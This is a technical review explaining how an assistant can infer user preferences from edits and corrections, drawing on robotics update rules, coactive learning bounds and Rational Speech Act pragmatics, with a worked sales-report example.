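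Generating more rubrics didn't solve the problem. GPT-4o-mini judged 48.0% of pairs correctly with four sampled rubrics and 46.8% with 32. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of this research, rubrics from one model resemble each other but differ widely from those of other models. Asking several models may therefore reveal more omissions than asking one model repeatedly. Models newer than those in RubricBench may also write better lists.

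These rubrics came from the request alone. A correction gives the model more information, and *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of this for text. A model infers a rubric from reviewers' comments on particular passages, uses it to predict the comments, and revises it where the predictions fail. For research proposals, one rubric grew from five criteria to nine, including clear wording and proper synthesis of the literature among the additions. Across six other fields, revision raised the rubrics' coverage of the reference criteria by an average of 1.17 points on a 10-point scale and lowered their precision by 0.19. A language model did the scoring. The researchers had generated the comments in those six fields from the reference criteria, so real comments might reveal less.

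*Rubricon* (2026) looks for omissions more directly. A model writes an answer that satisfies every criterion on the current list, and a reviewer says what is still missing. The model turns these gaps into new criteria, except for any that matter only to that answer. If the manager's list contained only direction, precision and length, "Sales fell 3.6%" would satisfy it. A reviewer might then ask what period the fall covers, and the assistant could add the time period to the list.

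### Long lists and short lists

A longer list is more likely to include the right dimension, but it also offers more wrong explanations. Suppose each irrelevant dimension has a 10% chance of changing in any given correction, independently of the others. The chance that at least one changes is 34% with four irrelevant dimensions on the list and 77% with 14.

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) compares several ways of handling this problem in robots, all using GPT-4o. One method only adds dimensions as corrections arrive. Another starts with a list meant to be exhaustive and removes whatever seems irrelevant to the correction. The paper's own method, FLEX, adds missing dimensions, broadens narrow ones (for example, from "laptop" to "electronics") and removes irrelevant ones. In simulated tasks where the list lacked one relevant object and included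 an irrelevant one, FLEX scored 1.00 on a scale from the worst possible path to the best. The method that only added dimensions scored 0.59, and the one that started with a long list scored 0.43.

The difference also grew over sequences of five corrections, as FLEX kept performing well while the other methods accumulated irrelevant dimensions and got worse. In one sequence, the user first told the robot to go near a bowl, wrongly thinking the bowl mattered. A robot that can only add dimensions would keep tracking the bowl even after the user told it to stop.

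A language model that removes dimensions may remove the one the correction was about. When Hwang and colleagues gave a model clear instructions, it kept every relevant measurement, and 79% of what it kept was relevant. With ambiguous instructions such as "Stay away", it kept 91% of the relevant measurements, and only 53% of what it kept was relevant. Deleting everything the model marked as irrelevant worked badly, especially as the number of demonstrations grew. They got better results by penalizing the reward function for using those measurements, which still let it use them if the demonstrations supported doing so.

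An assistant can similarly keep a doubtful dimension on the list but give it a low prior. It can start with the dimensions that the correction changed, since any other dimension adds zero to the sum, and add more if none of these explains the change well. Keeping doubtful dimensions matters most when a preference is unusual. FLEX relies on a language model's common sense, which according to the paper works for widely shared preferences but fails for personal or counterintuitive ones. If the manager simply dislikes the word "about", an assistant relying on common sense would probably attribute her edit to precision or brevity.

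## Updating weights from what the user changed

Once an assistant has a list of dimensions, it can adjust their weights according to how much the correction changed each one. Two simple rules for this come from robotics. The *all-at-once update*, which Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues introduced for robot arms in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017), changes the weight of every dimension that the correction altered. The *one-at-a-time update* changes only the weight of the dimension that the correction altered most. Bajcsy, Anca Dragan and two other researchers proposed it in 2018 to reduce unintended learning (Center for Human-Compatible AI, *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave*, 2018), and Ngui and colleagues cited the result for the same purpose in October 2026. The 2021 paper by Losey and colleagues derives and compares both rules.

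### Changing every weight at once

The derivation starts with the weighted sum and the assumption that people choose corrections that score well, if imperfectly, on their own reward function. It adds that they keep the corrected version close to the original, because larger corrections take more effort. Losey and colleagues express this as a probability:

probability of a correction ∝ exp(reward of the corrected version − *λ* × distance²)

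Here *exp* is the exponential function, the distance is between the original and corrected versions, and *λ* is a constant that sets how much effort matters. For a robot, each version is a whole path. The person pushes the arm only at one moment, so the robot bends its planned path smoothly around the push and treats the result as the path she wanted. An assistant that works with text can skip this step because it has both the original sentence and the corrected one.

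To get an exact probability, the robot would have to add up this expression for every correction the person could have made. That takes too long while the arm is moving, so Losey and colleagues approximate the total using the score of the original version. This gives:

log of the probability ≈ reward of the corrected version − reward of the original − *λ* × distance²

Maximizing this alone would make the weights grow without limit, since doubling them all doubles the difference in reward. A prior prevents this. It is a bell curve centred on the starting weights, so weights far from those start out improbable. The effort term doesn't depend on the weights and drops out. For a single correction, the best weights are those that maximize:

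(reward of the corrected version − reward of the original) − (new weights − old weights)² / (2 × learning rate)

The *learning rate* is the variance of the bell curve, and the squared term adds up the squared differences for all the weights. Setting the slope to zero for each weight gives the all-at-once update:

new weight = old weight + learning rate × change in that dimension

For example, suppose a correction raises precision by 0.4, the old weight on precision is 0, and the learning rate is 0.5. The assistant then picks the weight *w* that maximizes 0.4*w* − *w*². The slope, 0.4 − 2*w*, is zero at *w* = 0.2, which is the learning rate times the change in precision (0.5 × 0.4).

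The derivation implies that the learning rate should be high when the assistant knows little about the user and low when it has good reason to trust its starting weights. The rule ignores the user's effort, so two corrections that change the dimensions equally produce the same update, even if one took two seconds and the other ten minutes. The confidence formula from Bobu and colleagues, described in the previous section, does take effort into account.

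The rule also keeps only the best estimate of each weight and not the probabilities of the alternatives. In one simulation, this made the results only slightly worse. Losey and colleagues measured *regret*, the gap between the best possible result and the actual one. Normalized regret was 0.62 for their rule and 0.55 for a slower method that kept the probabilities. But the simulation had only one unknown weight, and the slower method considered only two values for it. With many dimensions, a single estimate leaves out much more uncertainty.

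### What the rule guarantees in the long run

Search engine researchers had already studied the same rule. In *coactive learning*, a system presents a result, the user returns an improved version, and the system learns from the difference. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, call their basic method the *preference perceptron*. It is the all-at-once update with starting weights of zero and a learning rate of 1. Because the weights start at zero, a different learning rate would multiply every weight by the same number and leave the ranking of results unchanged.

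The user's correction doesn't have to be the best possible version. *Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2015) describes a user who picks the best of the few alternatives she considers, such as a person correcting a machine translation. The paper formally assumes that her version closes at least a fixed share of the gap in value between the system's version and the best one. If the assistant's report is worth 4 to the manager, the best possible report is worth 10 and the share is one third, her correction must be worth at least 6.

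Under this assumption, average regret has an upper limit:

average regret after *T* requests ≤ 2 × *L* × *W* / (share × √*T*)

*W* is the length of the user's true list of weights (the square root of the sum of their squares), and *L* is the maximum length of a result's list of dimension values. If some corrections close less than the assumed share of the gap, the limit rises by the average shortfall divided by that share.

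The proof compares the system's weights with the user's. The system always shows the result it scores highest, so the user's version never scores higher under the system's current weights. Each correction therefore adds at most 4*L*² to the squared length of the weights, and after *T* requests their length is at most 2*L*√*T*. Every correction is a gain under the user's own weights, and the total gain equals the dot product of the learned and true weights. This is at most the product of their lengths, 2*LW*√*T*, so the average gain shrinks at least as fast as 1/√*T*. Since each gain is at least a fixed share of the regret, average regret must shrink too.

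Suppose *L* and *W* are both 1 and each correction closes at least half the gap. The limit on average regret is 0.4 after 100 requests and 0.2 after 400, so halving it takes four times as many requests. After four requests the limit is 2, the largest regret possible with these numbers, so the guarantee rules out no level of regret for a manager who has corrected the assistant only a few times.

Shivaswamy and Joachims also prove that no method can improve on the 1/√*T* rate in every case. In their worst case, each of the user's requests involves a dimension that has never come up before, so earlier corrections don't help.

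The guarantee covers only the results, so the learned weights can still be wrong when two dimensions, such as precision and brevity, always change together. The mistake will show only in a task that separates them, such as a request for a short summary in round numbers.

The assumption that users return improved versions is fairly realistic, at least for web searches. Shivaswamy and Joachims used data from 16 students who answered ten questions with Google, and moved the results each student had clicked to the top of the list. By five assessors' ratings, the new list was better than the original for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%. The rest were unchanged, mostly because the student had clicked only the top result or nothing. The guarantee also holds, on average, when some corrections are worse than the original, provided the user's corrections are improvements on average.

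The guarantee can also hold when the user changes something by accident, such as tilting the mug while lowering it, because the user may still prefer the result. The limit allows for the assistant learning the wrong thing about tilt, but the user still has to make the extra corrections.

### Changing one weight at a time

To reduce that extra work, Losey and colleagues assume that a person means to change only one dimension at any moment and that any other changes are accidental. The person can still correct several dimensions during a task, one after another.

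The robot then has to work out which dimension she meant. For each one, it asks how its own path would change if that dimension's weight changed. The better this expected change matches the actual correction, the more probable it is that she had that dimension in mind:

probability of the correction if she meant dimension *i* ∝ exp(|expected change for *i* · actual change|)

The dot means the robot multiplies the two lists of changes entry by entry and adds the results. The vertical bars remove any minus sign, since she may want more or less of the dimension.

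Calculating the expected changes is slow, so Losey and colleagues assume that changing a weight mainly affects its own dimension. The robot then only has to find the dimension that changed most. It applies the same formula as before to that dimension's weight and leaves the other weights unchanged.

This shortcut works badly when the intended change has a large side effect. Suppose the manager adds a missing caveat to a paragraph, which makes it 20 words longer. If length changed more than caution did, the assistant would conclude that she likes long reports. The full method could avoid this mistake because it accounts for the fact that putting more weight on caution also makes paragraphs longer.

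The result also depends on how the assistant measures each dimension. Losey and colleagues scaled theirs to be equally sensitive, but text has no obvious way to do this. If removing ten words counts as a change of 1.0 in brevity, removing "about" counts as 0.1. But if removing one word counts as 1.0, brevity will often change the most, and the assistant will keep learning that the user wants shorter sentences.

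Even with a good scale, the size of a change is weak evidence of how much a user cares. The user may have moved a dimension a long way because it was badly wrong, or because moving it was easy. Ngui and colleagues suggest, but have not yet tested, using corrections that stop where the result just becomes acceptable, since these could show how much a preference matters compared with the drawbacks of satisfying it.

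### The sales report under both rules

In the sales example, the manager changed "Sales rose about 4%" to "Sales fell 3.6%". Suppose this raised direction by 1.0, precision by 0.4 and brevity by 0.1. Suppose also that all the weights start at zero and the learning rate is 0.5. Later, she changed "about 12%" to "11.8%" elsewhere in the report, which raised precision by 0.4 and brevity by 0.1.

| | Direction | Precision | Brevity |
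|---|---|---|---|
| Changes in the first correction | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Weights after it, all-at-once | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Weights after it, one-at-a-time | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Changes in the second correction | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Weights after both, all-at-once | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Weights after both, one-at-a-time | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |

Next month, sales rise by 2.3%. The sentence "Sales rose 2.3%" scores 0.4 higher on precision and 0.1 higher on brevity than "Sales rose about 2%". After only the first correction, its total score under the all-at-once weights is higher by (0.2 × 0.4) + (0.05 × 0.1), or 0.085, so the assistant writes the decimal. Under the one-at-a-time weights, the two sentences score the same, so the assistant has no reason to change its usual style. After the second correction, the sentence with the decimal scores 0.08 higher under the one-at-a-time weights.

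The all-at-once update's small weight of 0.05 on brevity can have a large effect because the assistant picks the version with the highest total, and nothing on this short list counts against cutting text. If deleting all the commentary raised brevity by 1.0 without affecting direction or precision, the shorter report would score 0.05 higher, and the assistant would delete the commentary. The one-at-a-time update avoids this because its weight on brevity is still zero.

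More corrections like the second one would not show whether the manager wants decimals or just dislikes "about". Under the all-at-once update, each would add four times as much to precision as to brevity. Under the one-at-a-time update, brevity would never gain anything, even if she objected only to the extra word. A change from "Sales fell by 11.8%" to "Sales fell 11.8%" would be more useful because it alters only brevity, by 0.1, so both rules would add 0.05 to that weight.

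The factual error causes a separate problem, because its direction is not a personal preference. If the assistant includes the error in the one-at-a-time update, only the error's weight changes, and the weight on precision stays the same. If the assistant excludes the error, the same rule raises the weight on precision to 0.2 after one correction, which is too much, because the manager had to type some figure anyway. An assistant that estimates likelihoods can allow for this and can also use the wording of her reply.

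### Experiments with the two rules

Losey and colleagues first tested whether learning weights helps. Ten people, all with technical backgrounds, corrected a robot arm carrying a cup. The three tasks were to keep the cup upright, bring it closer to the table, and keep it away from a laptop. The arm either learned from their pushes or returned to its original path after each one. When it learned, people pushed with less force and for less time, and the arm performed the tasks better. They rated its understanding of what they wanted at 5.10 on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.70 when it did not learn. They did not find the learning arm significantly more predictable. Each task involved learning only one weight, so the two update rules were identical.

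A simulation then compared the all-at-once and one-at-a-time updates. The simulated person wanted a cup of coffee closer to the table and did not care how near it came to her. When she corrected the robot perfectly, the two updates worked equally well. When her corrections were noisy and tended to pull the cup towards her, she had to correct the robot for 5.24 timesteps on average under the all-at-once update and 3.56 under the one-at-a-time update. The all-at-once robot had wrongly learned to come closer to her, and she had to undo this. The simulation suits the one-at-a-time update particularly well, because only one weight needed to change and the researchers had made her noisy corrections consistently affect another.

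In the second user study, 12 people, 11 of them with technical backgrounds, tried both rules on two tasks. In one, the robot carried a cup too high above the table. In the other, it also held the cup at the wrong angle. Participants saw the original and desired paths before they started. The researchers told them which dimensions the robot knew about (the cup's height, its angle and the length of the path) and how the current rule worked, but not how to make corrections.

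| Result of one-at-a-time compared with all-at-once | Only height wrong | Height and angle wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Match between final and true weights | No significant difference | Better |
| Height on the final learned path | Worse | Better |
| Angle on the final learned path | Better | Better |
| Weight updates in the wrong direction | Fewer | Fewer |
| Time and force spent on corrections | No significant difference | No significant difference |

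Surprisingly, the rule that assumes people change one thing at a time did best when two things needed changing. This makes sense if people fixed the height and angle at different moments, because under the all-at-once update, fixing one could make the other worse.

When only the height was wrong, the one-at-a-time update helped the robot keep the correct angle but made it learn the height less well. Losey and colleagues do not explain this result. Some pushes meant to lower the cup may have tilted it more than they lowered it, in which case the robot would have updated only the angle.

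Participants thought the one-at-a-time robot was better at learning what they meant to change and left them less to undo. However, they did not feel that they taught it the task more successfully, and they spent no less time or effort on corrections, so the clear benefit in the simulation did not appear with real people. The path the robot followed during the task was also about equally good overall under both rules. The one-at-a-time update is a reasonable choice when accidental changes are common, but this small study doesn't show that it is better in general. It may work less well for users who don't know which rule the assistant follows, since they can't adapt their corrections to it.

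### Corrections that belong together

Both rules treat corrections as separate evidence and add up their effects. This can mislead an assistant when one correction repairs a side effect of another. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two robot arms carrying a bag of groceries to the wrong place. A person can push only one arm at a time. Her first push moves the bag in the right direction but squeezes or stretches it, and her second push restores its shape. A robot that considers the first push alone concludes that she doesn't mind damaging the bag.

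Their method scores the whole sequence under each possible set of weights:

evidence = total reward of the versions after each correction − effort of all the corrections

Later versions count for more. The robot then compares this score with the highest score the person could have achieved with the same number of corrections if those weights were her true ones. If she didn't care about the bag's shape, she could have moved the bag without making the effort to restore its shape, so the second push is evidence that she does care.

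Nine people tested the method by correcting two real robot arms, and the robot had to choose the right preference from three possibilities. It was right 82% of the time when it considered the whole sequence of corrections, 53% when it compared only the first and last paths, and 31% when it treated each correction separately, which is no better than random guessing (33%). In a simpler simulated task with a single robot, comparing only the first and last paths worked about as well as using the whole sequence, because people could fix nearly everything by the end.

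Edits to text can depend on each other in the same way. Suppose the manager adds a region's name to a heading, then deletes another word to keep it on one line. The deletion alone suggests that she likes short headings, but together the edits show that she wanted the region and had limited space. Comparing only the first and last headings would also work here, because the final heading has everything she wanted, but it would fail if she had also wanted the word she deleted.

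### When the user steps in

The timing of a correction is also evidence. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) used data from 120 people who watched a robot put shaped blocks into holes and could step in whenever they liked. The researchers tried to predict where each person wanted the block to go. Their predictions at the start of a correction used where the person had grabbed the robot and which way they were starting to move it. Adding the timing made these predictions more accurate when the researchers left out corrections from the last 10% of the robot's movement, but less accurate when the researchers included them. Timing didn't improve predictions made after the person had let go, because the robot's position by then was nearly enough to identify the goal.

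*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* uses 876 corrections from the same data to compare what happened before and after people stepped in. One model assumes that the person thought the robot's behaviour was getting steadily worse until she intervened. Another assumes that each part of her corrected path was better than the part it replaced. The first model was better at predicting when people would step in, and both were good at inferring the goal. A combination of the two did well at both tasks, including for people whose corrections were not in the training data.

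The same experiments cast doubt on the weighted sum that both update rules rely on. The researchers measured how far the inferred goals were from the true ones using KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. The model based on the corrected paths averaged 1.574 with a weighted sum and 0.073 with a small neural network, which can represent dimensions whose importance depends on one another. The dimensions described the robot's movement, so the difference may be smaller for text. But the importance of one dimension can depend on another in text too, as when a manager wants decimals only when the figures are small.

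Singh, Caniot and colleagues (2026), in *When, Where, and What to Correct*, used the timing of people's corrections to improve a real robot. Their method uses the moments just before each correction to learn when the robot is likely to need an adjustment. It uses the corrections themselves to learn which combinations of joint movements are worth trying, and the robot then finds the best adjustment by trial and error. Across three tasks that required precise movements, successes rose from 12 to 27 out of 36 attempts. A robot trained to copy the corrections succeeded 11 times, one fewer than with no corrections. The comparison isn't perfect, because the copying robot could adjust its joints in more ways, but the result supports the earlier caution against treating a correction as ideal behaviour.

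For an assistant that writes text, the closest equivalent is a user who interrupts a long answer or stops an agent partway through a task. If the manager lets the assistant write three paragraphs and stops it in the fourth, the problem is probably near where she stopped it. The timing of a correction to a finished report is less informative, because she may have noticed the mistake in the first line and read to the end before replying.

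## Reading the user's words and omissions

Both update rules use only what a correction changed. The correction's wording is also evidence, because the manager chose it over alternatives. Her "3.6%" suggests she cares about precision, and leaving the figure out would have suggested that she doesn't. *Pragmatic inference* is working out what someone means from what they chose to say and what they could have said instead.

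### The Rational Speech Act model

The *Rational Speech Act* (RSA) model turns pragmatic inference into a calculation. A listener works out what a speaker means by imagining how the speaker would choose words for a simpler listener. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Alice, who says "I ate some of the cookies". The sentence would be literally true if she had eaten all of them, but most people conclude that she left a few.

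Suppose that Alice either ate them all or left a few, that both are equally likely beforehand, and that she can say only "some" or "all". The model then has three steps:

1. A *literal listener* rules out whatever would make the sentence false. After "all", he is certain that she ate them all. After "some", both possibilities stay at 50%.
2. A *speaker* prefers sentences that lead the literal listener to the truth. If Alice ate them all, "all" gives him the right answer with probability 1 and "some" with probability 0.5, so she says "all" two thirds of the time and "some" one third. If she left a few, only "some" is true, so she always says it.
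3. A *pragmatic listener* reasons backwards from the speaker's choice. "Some" has a probability of 1 if she left a few and 1/3 if she ate them all, so the probability that she left a few is 1 / (1 + 1/3), or 75%.

In general:

speaker's probability of a sentence ∝ literal listener's probability of the true meaning × exp(−cost)

pragmatic listener's probability of a meaning ∝ prior × speaker's probability of the sentence

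The *cost* covers anything that makes a sentence harder to say, such as its length. If embarrassment made Alice half as ready to say "all", her "some" would be weaker evidence, and the probability that she left a few would fall from 75% to 67%. The inference is stronger when the speaker chooses her words more carefully. If Alice cubed the literal listener's probabilities before choosing, which exaggerates the differences between sentences, the 75% would rise to 90%.

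For a correction, the speaker's step supplies the likelihoods and the pragmatic listener's step gives the posterior.

### Why a sharp number suggests that precision matters

Alice's listener knows she is talking about how many cookies she ate, but the assistant doesn't know whether the manager's "3.6%" is about direction, precision or both. It therefore has to infer the manager's topic as well as her meaning. Kao, Wu and colleagues extended the model to infer both in *Nonliteral understanding of number words* (2014).

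In their examples, someone has bought a kettle, a watch or a laptop and says what it cost. The buyer may want to convey the price, the opinion that it was too high, or both, and may want to convey the price exactly or only approximately. The speaker in the model cares only about the parts she wants to convey:

probability of a sentence ∝ probability that a literal listener gets those parts right × exp(−cost)

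The pragmatic listener considers every combination of price, opinion and goal. If a buyer says a kettle cost $10,000, that price is extremely unlikely, but the sentence is a good way to convey that the kettle was too expensive. The listener concludes that the buyer is probably complaining about the price rather than stating it.

The same calculation explains why people hear "$50" as approximate and "$51" as exact. Kao and colleagues assume that *sharp* numbers, those not divisible by 10, take more effort to say. Someone giving the rough price of a $51 kettle can say either number and will usually pick the easier "50", but someone giving the exact price has to say "51".

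A simplified version shows how strong this evidence can be. Suppose the price is either $50 or $51, the buyer wants to convey it either exactly or approximately, and all four combinations are equally likely. Kao and colleagues set the effort of saying a round number at 1 and found that an effort of 3.4 for a sharp number best reproduced the difference in how people interpret the two. With these values, a buyer who wants to convey only the approximate price says "51" 8% of the time.

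| What the buyer says | Probability that the buyer wants to be exact | Probability that the stated price is exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| "50" | 35% | 68% |
| "51" | 86% | 93% |

To test the full model, the researchers asked 120 people to read 15 short scenarios each and rate how likely various prices were. People interpreted sharp numbers more exactly than round ones, and their ratings correlated at 0.968 with the model's predictions. The researchers had tuned two of the model's settings to the same ratings, including the effort of saying a sharp number, though a wide range of values for that effort gave a similar overall fit. When they made all numbers equally easy to say, the model no longer reproduced the difference between round and sharp numbers. When they removed the uncertainty about the buyer's goal, it predicted only literal interpretations of the prices.

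The assumption that round numbers take less effort may not hold for the manager. They are easier in conversation, but someone looking at a spreadsheet can copy "3.6%" more easily than she can round it. If "50" and "51" took equal effort in the simplified example, hearing "51" would leave the probability that the buyer wants to be exact at 50%, where it started. So a sharp number is good evidence of a wish for precision only if a round number would have been easier.

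### The manager's reply in numbers

Suppose 70% of managers in this position care only about the direction, and 30% care about both direction and precision. The table gives invented probabilities for two possible replies to "Sales rose about 4%" and for a later edit elsewhere in the report.

| What the manager cares about | Prior | Replies "fell 3.6%" | Replies "fell" | Later changes "about 12%" to "11.8%" |
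|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction only | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Direction and precision | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.8 |

The remaining probability belongs to other replies, such as "fell about 4%". If the manager replies "fell 3.6%", the probability that precision matters to her is:

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 = 0.63

If she replies only "fell", it is:

(0.3 × 0.05) / (0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.015 / 0.365 = 0.04

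With these numbers, leaving the figure out is stronger evidence than including it. A manager who wants precision is four times as likely to type the figure as one who doesn't, but only a tenth as likely to leave it out.

Suppose she did reply "fell 3.6%", and later changes "about 12%" to "11.8%". The 0.63 becomes the new prior, and the probability rises to 0.96:

(0.63 × 0.8) / (0.63 × 0.8 + 0.37 × 0.05) = 0.96

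The all-at-once update raised the weight on precision equally for both corrections. Here the later correction raises that weight much more, because no factual error prompted it.

The result depends heavily on the likelihoods. If half of the managers who care only about direction would copy the figure from their screens, the first reply raises the probability to only 0.41. The calculation also assumes that, for a manager with given preferences, the two corrections are independent. If she pasted figures from the same spreadsheet both times, the second correction is weaker evidence than the calculation assumes, and 0.96 is too high.

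### Learning preferences from what people say

In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) tested whether a program can learn preferences from comments in people's own words. They first had 104 pairs of people play a game. One player had eight seconds to steer a robot and collect coloured shapes without knowing what they were worth. The other could see their values and sent comments after each round. These comments took three main forms:

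- *Praise or criticism*, such as "Not a good move", appeared in 63% of rounds. It applies to everything the player has just done.
- *Descriptions*, such as "I think Yellow is bad", appeared in 34%. They apply only to the dimensions they mention.
- *Remarks about a better action*, such as "Top left would have been better", appeared in 6%. They apply to whatever that action would have involved.

The researchers then replaced the learning player with programs. The literal program measured how positive each comment was and adjusted the weights of the dimensions the comment applied to. The pragmatic program also treated a mention without praise or criticism, such as "pink circles", as praise, and after each comment it lowered the weights of the dimensions the comment didn't cover.

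With 148 new people as teachers, the pragmatic program averaged 42.8% of the maximum score and the literal one 34.7%. A small neural network that learned from the earlier games scored 35.0%. Human learners had averaged 44.3%, but they had extra information because they could see their scores. In a separate test that replayed earlier comments, the pragmatic program scored 58.2% and the literal one 40.6% when they learned only from descriptions.

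The researchers added both rules at the same time, so the rule about omissions may not account for all of the gain. That rule also suits a game in which the player has time to collect only a few objects and needs to know which are best. In a sales report it could do harm, because every comment about decimals would make the assistant give less weight to getting the direction right.

People's words can also help explain their choices. In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) give the example of a user who says "I'd like the JetBlue flight" when that flight is also expensive. Her choice alone might suggest that she likes expensive flights. But she named the airline, not the price, so the airline probably mattered more, and she may still prefer to pay less.

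Their model assumes that people choose words partly to get the right flight now and partly to describe what they like in general:

probability of the words = *α* × probability if she is only picking out a flight + (1 − *α*) × probability if she is only describing her preferences

The researchers set *α* to 0.5. To test the model, they collected 2,568 messages from 813 games in which one person had to help another choose flights. Eight dimensions, including airline, price and number of stops, determined which flight was best. The model read a player's messages, estimated the weight of each dimension and chose a flight from each new set of three.

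| What the model learned from | Best flight chosen |
|---|---|
| Only the flight that the words picked out | 52.8% |
| Only the words as a description of preferences | 57.8% |
| Both | 59.1% |

Random guessing would score 33%, and knowing three of the eight weights perfectly but nothing about the others would score 60.2%. A few ordinary messages were about as informative as knowing those three weights. The words helped most at first because people tended to mention their strongest preferences. The choices became more useful over several rounds because they kept adding evidence about dimensions that people hadn't mentioned.

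Combining the two sources added only 1.3 percentage points to the result from words alone. A version told which source to trust in each round would have scored 62.9%. It is hard to tell whether a user who asks for "the cheap jetblue flight" likes JetBlue or is only identifying the flight. Lin and colleagues tested the model on the 91 games in which the players had communicated best, so the results may be worse for ordinary users. Researchers have since used flight choices in a five-round test of language models.

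### Treating unmentioned dimensions as irrelevant

An assistant can learn from omissions with less guesswork if it first asks what mattered. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) asks people which of two options they prefer and which dimensions were important to the choice. The method assumes that any dimension a person doesn't mention is irrelevant, so it creates new comparisons by swapping the two options' values on those dimensions and keeping the person's preference the same. If the options differ on *k* unmentioned dimensions, one answer produces up to 2^*k* − 1 new comparisons.

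Suppose the manager replaces "Sales rose about 4%" with "Sales fell 3.6%" and, when asked, says that only the direction mattered. Swapping precision, brevity or both gives three more comparisons:

| Values swapped | Preferred sentence | Rejected sentence |
|---|---|---|
| None (her correction) | Sales fell 3.6% | Sales rose about 4% |
| Precision | Sales fell 4% | Sales rose by 3.6% |
| Brevity | Sales fell by 3.6% | Sales rose 4% |
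| Precision and brevity | Sales fell about 4% | Sales rose 3.6% |

The manager would probably agree with every row, since she wants the right direction however the sentence presents the figure. But the preferred sentence is more precise in two of the four comparisons and less precise in the other two, and the same is true of brevity, so a reward function fitted to all four would give precision and brevity a weight of zero. That conclusion is too strong, because the comparisons show only that direction matters more to her than precision and brevity combined, and she could still want decimals.

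Peng and colleagues distinguish two ways of creating comparisons. If a dimension is *irrelevant in general*, the method can give it any value, but if it is only *irrelevant here*, the method can only swap the values the two options already have. In the sales example, the general version could create sentences such as "Sales fell 3.5714%", as if the manager would be equally happy with them. The researchers chose the narrower version because it is more cautious, but did not compare the two.

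In simulations, people judged mushrooms that differed along six dimensions, such as colour, smell and texture. The researchers combined the swaps with direct questions about each dimension, such as which mushroom had the better colour. This took fewer comparisons than learning only from which mushroom people preferred, especially when just one dimension mattered. It also did better with real descriptions of flight preferences from Lin and colleagues' data, after GPT-4 identified the dimensions each description mentioned.

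Peng and colleagues then ran a study with 36 people, who each answered 30 questions. One group of 12 only chose between mushrooms, a second group also compared them on every dimension, and a third did both and also described what mattered. The third group's answers produced the most accurate reward functions, particularly when few dimensions mattered. This group did not report significantly more difficulty or frustration than the first group, or take significantly longer. With 12 people per group, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

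The researchers told the participants exactly which dimensions to value and asked them to say what was important, so leaving a dimension out effectively marked it as unimportant. Nobody asked the manager what mattered when she typed "No, sales fell 3.6%", so her omissions are weaker evidence of what she doesn't care about.

### Users who are not careful teachers

The main objection to pragmatic inference is that people don't choose every word to teach an assistant. A manager who types only "fell" may want decimals but be in a hurry, or may not have thought about them yet.

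The assistant can include this possibility in its likelihoods. Suppose that some managers who want decimals reply carelessly, in the same way as those who care only about the direction. The probability that precision matters then depends on how common such replies are:

| Share of careless replies | After "fell 3.6%" | After "fell" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 0.04 |
| 20% | 0.59 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.52 | 0.19 |
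| All | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Carelessness weakens evidence from what users omit much more than evidence from what they say. If one reply in five is careless, the figure after "fell 3.6%" hardly changes, while the figure after "fell" nearly triples. So an assistant should be slower to conclude that a user doesn't care about something she left out than that she cares about something she mentioned.

In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) studied what happens when a robot misjudges whether a person is trying to teach it. In their example, a robot watches a person walk along a pavement and has to work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, someone trying to teach the robot would walk on the grass to show this, but someone who isn't might still take the pavement. A robot that assumes the person is teaching therefore concludes that the grass is forbidden, which may be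 wrong if she just happened to take the pavement.

Milli and Dragan proved that the four possible combinations rank as follows, from best to worst, with ties possible:

1. The person teaches, and the robot assumes that she does.
2. The person teaches, but the robot interprets her actions literally.
3. The person doesn't teach, and the robot interprets her actions literally.
4. The person doesn't teach, but the robot assumes that she does.

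A robot with the right assumption does at least as well as one with the wrong assumption, which puts 1 above 2 and 3 above 4. A literal robot does at least as well with teaching as without it, which puts 2 above 3.

The literal robot has the better worst case, but not necessarily the better average. If half of all people teach, a robot that assumes everyone does might score 10 points with those who teach and 4 with those who don't, for an average of 7. A literal robot that scores 6 and 5 with the same two groups would average 5.5. The better choice depends on how many people teach and how much each mistake lowers the score.

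The experimental results favour the literal robot more strongly. Milli and Dragan used data from 60 people who moved around a grid whose coloured tiles could be safe or dangerous. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. The others also earned points for how well someone else did after watching them, so they had a reason to teach. When people weren't trying to teach, the robot that assumed they were did worse than the literal one. Even when they were trying, its accuracy was slightly lower than the literal robot's, though not significantly.

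One reason is that people taught in different ways, or not at all. In the group with a reason to teach, the researchers' model of teaching fit only 70% of people better than the literal model did. But when the researchers simulated this mix of people, the robot that assumed people were teaching was still more accurate than the literal one. Real people must therefore have differed from the model in other ways too.

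A model that predicts people's behaviour better won't necessarily fix this, because it can still infer their preferences less well. Milli and Dragan prove it with a small example, which works equally well with nine invented replies from managers whose preferences are known:

| Reply | Managers who care only about direction | Managers who want decimals |
|---|---|---|
| "Fell" | 2 | 0 |
| "Fell 3.6%" | 1 | 2 |
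| "Fell 3.6%, and keep the decimals" | 0 | 4 |

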